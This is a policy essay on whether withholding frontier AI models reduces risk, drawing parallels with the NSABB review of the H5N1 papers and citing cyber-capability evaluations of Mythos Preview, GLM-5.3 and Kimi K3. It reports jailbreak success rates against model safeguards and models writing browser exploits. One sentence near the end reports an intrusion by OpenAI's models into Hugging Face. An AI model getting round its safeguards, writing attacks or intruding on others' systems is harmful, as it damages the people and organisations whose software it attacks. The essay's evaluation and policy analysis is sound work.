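A skilled reader can learn from a paper how to do something, but a model can do part of the work. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. Readers of the H5N1 papers, by contrast, still needed a laboratory and years of practice to use the methods. An editor can therefore assume that a technical paper is useful mainly to experts, but a developer cannot assume this of a model.

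How much a model differs from a paper depends on the field. A model can carry out an attack on software from start to finish, but in biology somebody still has to do the physical work, so a model helps much as a very good paper or a patient colleague would. Some publications also include tools that do part of the work, such as the code that Microsoft's protein-design team placed in its most restricted tier. NSABB's question of whether information is "immediately enabling" applies to both papers and models, but a reviewer of a model has to ask it about people with much less skill.

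A developer can release a model on weaker evidence and correct a mistake later, because it can withdraw hosted access, whereas a journal cannot take back a published paper. A developer can also test safeguards on a less dangerous model first, but a journal cannot test a redaction on a milder version of the same paper. In April 2026 Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on an Opus model before relying on them for models like Mythos Preview, according to a statement that Willison quotes.

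Withdrawing a model does not undo harm, however, because a user who has already obtained an exploit keeps it. Withdrawal also hurts customers, as the Fable shutdown showed, so a developer may hesitate to use it. Open-weight models, like published papers, cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them.

The two fields also differ in who judges. NSABB reviewed other people's work, while OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each decided whether their own product was safe enough to sell or give away. However, NSABB had ties to NIH, so it was arguably not fully independent either, and developers now invite outsiders to check their evidence, as OpenAI did for the gpt-oss release.

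METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, so the review improved the evidence. But OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

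The sixth urgent recommendation was to explain what would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and needed approval to publish its account. It removed one passage at OpenAI's request but said its conclusions had not changed.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company asked for a review of its methods because few outside organisations could have run the experiments. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors whatever they find, and approves their publications to protect confidential information and check facts. These terms are understandable for a company sharing secrets, but they leave the developer in control of the scope, the timetable and part of what the public learns. The closest counterpart in biology is the type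 H case, in which the authors controlled who could test a claim that later turned out to be wrong.

Finally, withholding a model usually leaves others with more information for reproducing what was withheld than redacting a passage does. The developer may publish smaller models from the same family, a description of the training method, and test scores that show the effort is worthwhile. OpenAI accepted in 2019 that secrecy about GPT-2 could not last, since it had already described the model and released the smaller versions. AlphaFold 3's published method also helped other groups build substitutes.

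Redacted papers have a milder form of the same weakness, because experts can still learn from the published conclusion that the experiment works. A better argument for withholding is that training a large model is expensive. Someone who has read a description of the model still needs the data, staff and computing power to train one, and Wallace and colleagues assumed that even a well-funded attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This protection weakens as training gets cheaper, and it is also weaker if a released sibling already has most of the missing model's abilities, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did.

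### Proposals for outside review

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) drew on discussions with researchers and on the experience of biosecurity and computer security. It made six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report what a paper contributes, its possible consequences and the computing power it took.
2. They should discuss such consequences routinely with colleagues.
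3. Research leaders should review consequences early in a project.
4. They should commend researchers who identify risks.
5. Conferences and journals should check how seriously authors have considered consequences.
6. They should set up a separate review to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

The most useful idea is Partnership on AI's proposal that different people should judge how well a paper discusses its risks and how dangerous it is. Peer reviewers would reward a thorough discussion, while a separate group of experts from several fields would judge the danger and could suggest redaction, staged release or access to code for vetted people. If peer reviewers rejected papers because of the risks that authors listed, authors would learn to list fewer. A company that reports alarming test results faces a similar problem, since its candour may give a regulator a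 reason to intervene.

The recommendations suit academic papers better than commercial models. A company can release a model without submitting anything to a journal, and Partnership on AI acknowledged that the line between publishing research and launching a product is often unclear. It encouraged the field to explore a body like NSABB, but noted that NSABB covers only one country and that nobody knows whether the journals would have followed its original advice on H5N1.

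By 2026 the debate had moved to the models themselves. In May the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI, the department's testing centre, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Tech Policy Press objected that the agreements were voluntary and that CAISI was not independent of industry influence.

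The president's executive order in June gave the work to other agencies. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA were to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, and that the order did not mention CAISI. Developers may give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the order says it creates no licensing system. NSABB published its criteria and its reasons, but the administration did not publish its framework, which it finished by August. AI Now Institute reports that only the participating companies would know the details.

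Others want reviewers with more power or more independence. The think tank Third Way proposed that CAISI decide which models are safe to release, partly because a government agency can more easily use classified information. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes such approval, argues that once a release needs permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". The Fable dispute lends some support to this objection, since the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic when it issued the order. But officials intervened without any approval system, so decisions can become political even when no approval is required.

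The Council on Foreign Relations published a proposal to have public-interest institutions run the tests, for example by pairing the research organisation RAND with civil-rights nonprofits. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House, called for compulsory outside audits of developers' safety claims. Buchanan also advises Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants independent evaluators to work inside the laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

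Congress has moved in the same direction. In July, the original FRONTIER Act proposed audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By September, Senate negotiators wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills under discussion in early December.

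| Scheme | Who examines the model | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review under the June order | Federal agencies | None formally |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developer would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary could block a model |

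The voluntary scheme may be less voluntary than it looks. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The SAFE AI draft would require tests both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one, which would address the complaint that NSABB saw the H5N1 work too late. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

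### What a body like NSABB could add

NSABB, an advisory board, published an account of its 12 to 6 vote that lets readers compare both sides' judgements about directness and benefit. No comparable document exists for Llama 2 or Mythos Preview. Outsiders know what each company decided and the reasons it chose to give, but not whether anyone inside objected.

A board could also find out how close other laboratories are to releasing equivalent models. Before OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether others would soon publish similar models, and afterwards it mostly could not learn how attempts to reproduce GPT-2 were going. Competing companies have good reasons to keep such information from one another, but they might give it in confidence to a board, which could then tell a developer whether a restriction was likely to remain effective for weeks or for a year.

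METR suggested that developers could show their thresholds to outside reviewers before running the tests that depend on them. A board would also be well placed to keep these thresholds confidential and later confirm that the company had not changed them to fit the results.

An AI review board would have trouble checking the results themselves. NSABB's members could read a manuscript in two hours, but testing a leading model takes computing power, specialised staff and the developer's cooperation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations proposal, no institution has yet done such evaluation at scale. A board without its own laboratory would mostly review methods, as METR did for gpt-oss.

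The workload would differ too. The government sent NSABB six manuscripts in more than a decade, whereas Anthropic alone released several leading models in 2026. A printed paper stays the same after review, but developers change a hosted model's safeguards, and people find new uses for open weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has described an alternative in which the government continuously evaluates such models and responds when it finds an unacceptable risk, which would take a permanent staff rather than a board that meets on request.

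An advisory board also could not enforce its advice. Journals risked little money by waiting for NSABB, but a company might lose customers to a competitor that released first. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes an authority for the life sciences that would do more than advise. Even a strong American authority could not stop a developer in another country from releasing an equivalent model. NSABB faced the same limit with Fouchier's paper, which needed a Dutch licence whatever the board advised.

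## Whether withholding one model reduces risk

Withholding a model lowers risk only if it denies the capability to people who would misuse it, does so for long enough to matter, and hinders defenders no more than attackers. Earlier decisions failed on different conditions. Withholding the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model denied people almost nothing, because Meta released a more capable one on the same day. Access restrictions on the first LLaMA model lasted only days. The redaction of the type H sequence lasted 14 months, but it also kept the sequence from specialists who could have helped to show that the existing antitoxin worked.

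### When publication helps attackers or defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe studied the third condition in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). AI researchers had been borrowing an argument from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually gets it repaired. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the argument carries over to AI. Publication gives the same knowledge to both sides, and they thought the result depends on five things:

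- whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway;
- whether attackers are able to understand and apply it;
- how many more people would work on a defence after publication;
- whether an effective defence is possible;
- how easily the defence can reach everyone who needs it.

The first two factors determine how much attackers gain, and the other three how much defenders gain. Publishing an ordinary software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers, because the software's maker can write a fix and send it to users over the internet. Misuse of AI often exploits people and institutions instead, and a software update can't stop readers from believing a convincing article. GPT-2 was similarly hard to defend against, since nine months of work did not produce an adequate detector for its text.

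Whether withholding Claude Mythos Preview reduces risk is harder to judge. Its main danger was to software, which people can repair, but the computer-security argument for release is about publishing one flaw at a time. A model that finds thousands of flaws can overwhelm the volunteers who repair them, and getting the defence to everyone then becomes the main constraint.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to estimate the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights. An analyst works through six steps:

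1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that these studies were not good enough to establish the marginal risk. For example, a study that shows a model giving dangerous information completes only part of the fourth step if the same information is easy to find with a search engine.

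The answers depend heavily on which models are used as the baseline. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If that frontier includes hosted models, the standard is loose, because a model could be weaker than the best hosted models and still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download. Developers of hosted models can block requests and close accounts. For a criminal who cannot get past these safeguards, the relevant baseline is the best open-weight model.

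### A worked example

The three conditions can be combined in a rough formula:

net benefit = (monthly harm from release × share blocked × months withheld) + value of fixes made meanwhile − benefits forgone

Suppose releasing a model would cause $10 million of harm a month. Withholding it prevents half of that harm for six months, until someone else offers an equivalent, and so avoids $30 million of harm. Defenders with early access make fixes worth $25 million more than they would have made after a full release. Legitimate users lose $7 million a month by going without the model, or $42 million in all. Withholding the model therefore has a net benefit of $13 million.

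All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones in any of the cases. They are useful for seeing what happens when something goes wrong.

| Hypothetical case ($ million) | Harm avoided | Value of fixes | Benefits forgone | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The restriction lasts six months | 30 | 25 | 42 | +13 |
| The weights leak after one month | 5 | 0 | 42 | −37 |
| A rival releases equivalent weights after two months | 10 | 2 | 14 | −2 |
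| The restriction lasts, but patching is slow | 30 | 5 | 42 | −7 |

A leak of the withheld model is the worst case because malicious users get a copy while honest users keep waiting for permission, as happened with LLaMA.

A rival's release ends the protection gained by withholding the model. It also ends the cost, since legitimate users can now use the rival's model. If fixes had arrived at a steady rate, the benefit and the cost would have shrunk in the same proportion, leaving a net benefit of about $4 million. The net benefit is negative here because after two months people are still checking most of the reports, and few fixes have reached users.

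In the last case the restriction works perfectly and still does more harm than good, because defenders do not use the time.

The result is most sensitive to the monthly harm, which is also the least known figure. With the other figures from the first row, withholding breaks even at about $5.7 million a month. At $1 million it loses $14 million, and at $100 million it gains $283 million. A one-in-10,000 chance each month of an attack costing $100 billion also gives an expected harm of $10 million a month, but nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so two careful people can agree on everything else and still disagree about whether to withhold.

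The formula also assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate, so each month of withholding permanently prevents a month's worth of harm. Harm might instead surge when attackers first get a capability, then fade as defenders adapt. Withholding would then mostly delay the surge, and nearly all of its benefit would have to come from software fixes made in the meantime. Anthropic made this kind of argument for limiting Mythos Preview. On this view, how quickly people fix software matters more than how long the model stays restricted.

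The effect of withholding a model has to be measured by the share of harm it prevents, not the share of attackers it stops. Withholding might stop 95 per cent of would-be attackers but prevent only 20 per cent of the harm, if the other 5 per cent are intelligence agencies and well-organised criminals who can build or steal what they need.

### How far open-weight models lag

A restriction on a hosted model can work only until someone releases the weights of an equally capable model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for cybersecurity by comparing open-weight models with the hosted models that had reached the same level earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

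The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded novice to those suited to an expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The upper figure comes from simulated networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. In one that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

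The American testing centre CAISI independently reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also matches the model's cyber capabilities to those of Opus 4.6.

AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both could solve reliably, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Opus 4.6 about $15. An attacker who waits for the open-weight version may therefore get the same capability at less than half the price, with nobody monitoring how they use it.

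AISI warned against using these figures to predict when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models of February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. A lag measured during steady progress is a poor guide to how long others need to repeat a jump. CAISI's results on ExploitBench show the size of the April jump. The test measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known browser flaws into exploits, and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent to GLM-5.2's 21 per cent.

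The same results complicate the claim that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, 71 per cent to 66, but scored only 41 per cent on ExploitBench. The withholding period may therefore have been much shorter for finding and solving security problems than for writing exploits, the ability Anthropic had most emphasised.

### Open-weight models after Mythos Preview

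Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
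| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model so far, but it was far behind the leaders and well short of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. It still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if it was directed to and given access to the network. A criminal who targets such companies does not need the best model, so an open-weight model can remove much of the benefit of a restriction before it equals the restricted model. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks.

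The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model may be weak in this field because Moonshot trained it on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, as an American official had alleged. Fable's classifiers block most advanced requests about attacks, so answers collected from it would contain little of that skill. If this is right, restricting a model's dangerous answers also slows imitators, a benefit the formula above leaves out. But the accusation was unproven, and a company can be weaker at one subject than at another for many other reasons.

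If withholding the model slowed other developers, it did not slow them for long. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during the delay. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change them.

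Whether GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview is disputed. Anthropic's researchers thought it came close enough to matter. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. In their simulations, simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the claim also makes its decision in April look better, because a head start is more useful if the danger did arrive.

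Other tests put GLM-5.3 somewhat lower. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, but it was behind the leading models. Using an index compiled by Epoch AI, Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best hosted models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

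These findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 could do what had made Mythos Preview alarming, but less reliably or on fewer targets. An experiment at Epoch AI supports this reading. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. The Firefox project cost more than $100,000 including preparation. They spent a similar amount trying to compromise Google's Chrome and failed. By the autumn, then, a person with moderate means could download a model that wrote working attacks on a major browser, which is roughly what Anthropic had wanted to delay.

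Moonshot tried a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. It removed material related to cybersecurity from the training data. AsiaOne reported that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent. Filtering made the model fail about twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor because general programming skill kept improving. Filtering in this field may therefore only slow the growth of the dangerous ability.

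### How long restrictions lasted

Each period in the table starts with the decision to withhold, or with the announcement of the restriction if the decision date is unknown.

| Item withheld | Leak | Reproduction or rival equivalent | Voluntary release |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers, 2011 | None known | None known | A little over 5 months and about 7 months |
| Type H sequence, 2013 | None known | 14 months | None before that |
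| Largest GPT-2 model, 2019 | None known | About 6 months | About 9 months |
| First LLaMA weights, 2023 | Within days | Overtaken by the leak | Overtaken by the leak |
| Llama 2 34B, 2023 | None known | A stronger Llama 2 model was public from the first day | None after more than 3 years |
| AlphaFold 3 weights, 2024 | None known | Just over 6 months for most uses; closer to 2 years for the hardest | 6 months, for academics only |
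| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Outsiders used it from the first day, without the weights | About 3 weeks (GPT-5.5, hosted); nearly 5 months (GLM-5.3, open-weight, if it counts as equivalent) | 9 weeks, as Fable 5 with safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 weights, 2026 | None known | None known | About 2 weeks |

Any leaks happened early. They depended on how widely the developer had shared the item and had little to do with how hard the item was to build.

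Public substitutes for GPT-2, AlphaFold 3 and Mythos Preview all appeared after about five or six months. These cases don't establish a general rule, because the three models needed very different amounts of money and skill to reproduce. People also choose to reproduce what they find useful, so the known reproductions are of models that somebody wanted to reproduce quickly. The type H sequence stayed withheld for longer because hardly anyone had the bacterium.

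The length of a period is also no measure of its value. The six months before others reproduced AlphaFold 3 protected nobody, because Google DeepMind had already judged the model safe. Z.ai's two weeks gave outsiders time to test GLM-5.3 and the company time to adjust its safeguards, but were too short for many people to repair their software.

The restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders more time, but most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported still had no known fix in November. Even a finished fix may come too late. In the Firefox experiment, the model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each fix helped the attacker during that gap, so in the terms of the worked example, a fix can have a negative value until people install it. Mozilla and Google now ship browser updates every week, but Ament and colleagues needed less than two days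 for an attack and expect that real attackers could be faster.

### Why no case gives a clean test

Two things are missing from every case: a count of misuse, and a view of what would have happened without the restriction.

A company that finds an intruder on its network can seldom tell whether a model wrote the exploit, let alone which model. Developers have records of requests only for hosted models, so misuse is hardest to monitor when people can download a model and run it themselves, which is also the kind of release that most needs monitoring. Biological attacks are so rare that their absence is only weak evidence that publication review reduces risk.

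The release of GLM-5.3 came closest to a natural experiment, since it made abilities like those of Mythos Preview publicly available. In early autumn, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded from this that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more incidents but nothing like a disaster. The result would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

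A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software then followed, along with reports of more hacking, in what people in the field named Black October. At the end of that month, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. He also thought "fine" had been the wrong word for a period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software, at considerable cost.

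The quiet September and the busy October are not enough to show whether withholding one model reduces risk. By September, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for five months, so withholding it may have caused the calm. If so, the calm is little evidence of what would have happened after an open release in April. Attackers may also have needed a few weeks to learn to use the new model. The flaws disclosed in October were not necessarily used in attacks, and defenders who successfully used AI to search for flaws would also produce many disclosures. Even where criminals did use AI, they might have used a hosted model or an older one.

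Researchers could in principle run a better test by comparing attacks on software that Project Glasswing had examined with attacks on similar software it had not, to see whether they diverged after GLM-5.3 came out. But Anthropic chose partners whose software is widely used, and attackers prefer the same targets, so the two groups would differ from the start. Victims would also need to report attacks consistently. Without such a study, people will keep interpreting the same events according to their prior expectations.

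### Delay, false security and the concentration of power

Those who think a delay is enough argue that withholding a model can help even if others later match it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can act before others get the same capability without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues make this case for Mythos Preview, pointing to the flaws that defenders found through Project Glasswing before similar models were widely available. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the delay has to be judged by the flaws repaired on users' machines, and there is much less evidence of repairs than of discoveries.

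The objection about false security is that a famous withheld model draws attention away from the ones people can already download. Joshua Saxe makes this objection in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, which describes a criminal economy in which different groups sell one another access, tools and payment services. No single difficult task limits most of this economy, so an open-weight model that helps a little with many tasks could change it more than a model that excels at one. This is a serious challenge to Anthropic's presentation of the danger, which relied on spectacular exploits. Withholding Mythos Preview could still have reduced risk, since a stronger model would presumably have helped the same criminals more.

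In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) repeated the objection that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without the restricted model. GLM-5.3 suggests that this was no reason to relax, because open-weight models got better at exploiting flaws within the year. An organisation that treated April's announcement as a warning about its own near future would have been better prepared than one that dismissed it as marketing, or one that assumed withholding the model had contained the danger.

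Z.ai made the argument about power when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that advanced tools for cyber defence should be available to open-source developers and small security teams rather than belong to a few companies with closed models, as Baptista and Chen reported. Z.ai had an obvious interest in saying so, and it too gave vetted partners access first. Still, these developers and teams do much of the repair work that the case for delay depends on. Open-weight models also let defenders work without sending sensitive code to another company or worrying that the company will withdraw the model. Hugging Face used open-weight models when it fought off an intrusion by OpenAI's models in July, according to The Decoder.

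The burden of restriction falls unevenly. A large software company in the programme gets the best model early, while a volunteer gets a list of flaws to repair. Paying people to check and repair flaws would help the volunteer without giving anyone else access to the model.

The two sides disagree more about who should control the delay than about the delay itself. A developer that alone decides how long to withhold a model, who gets it in the meantime and what would end the restriction also decides which competitors and defenders must wait. Someone can accept that five months of preparation were worth having in 2026 and still object that a single company decided who got them. Setting an end date, or publishing a test for ending the restriction, would partly answer that objection while keeping the delay. Defenders would also know how long they have, and the measured lag of open-weight models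 suggests that in cybersecurity they should plan for months rather than years.
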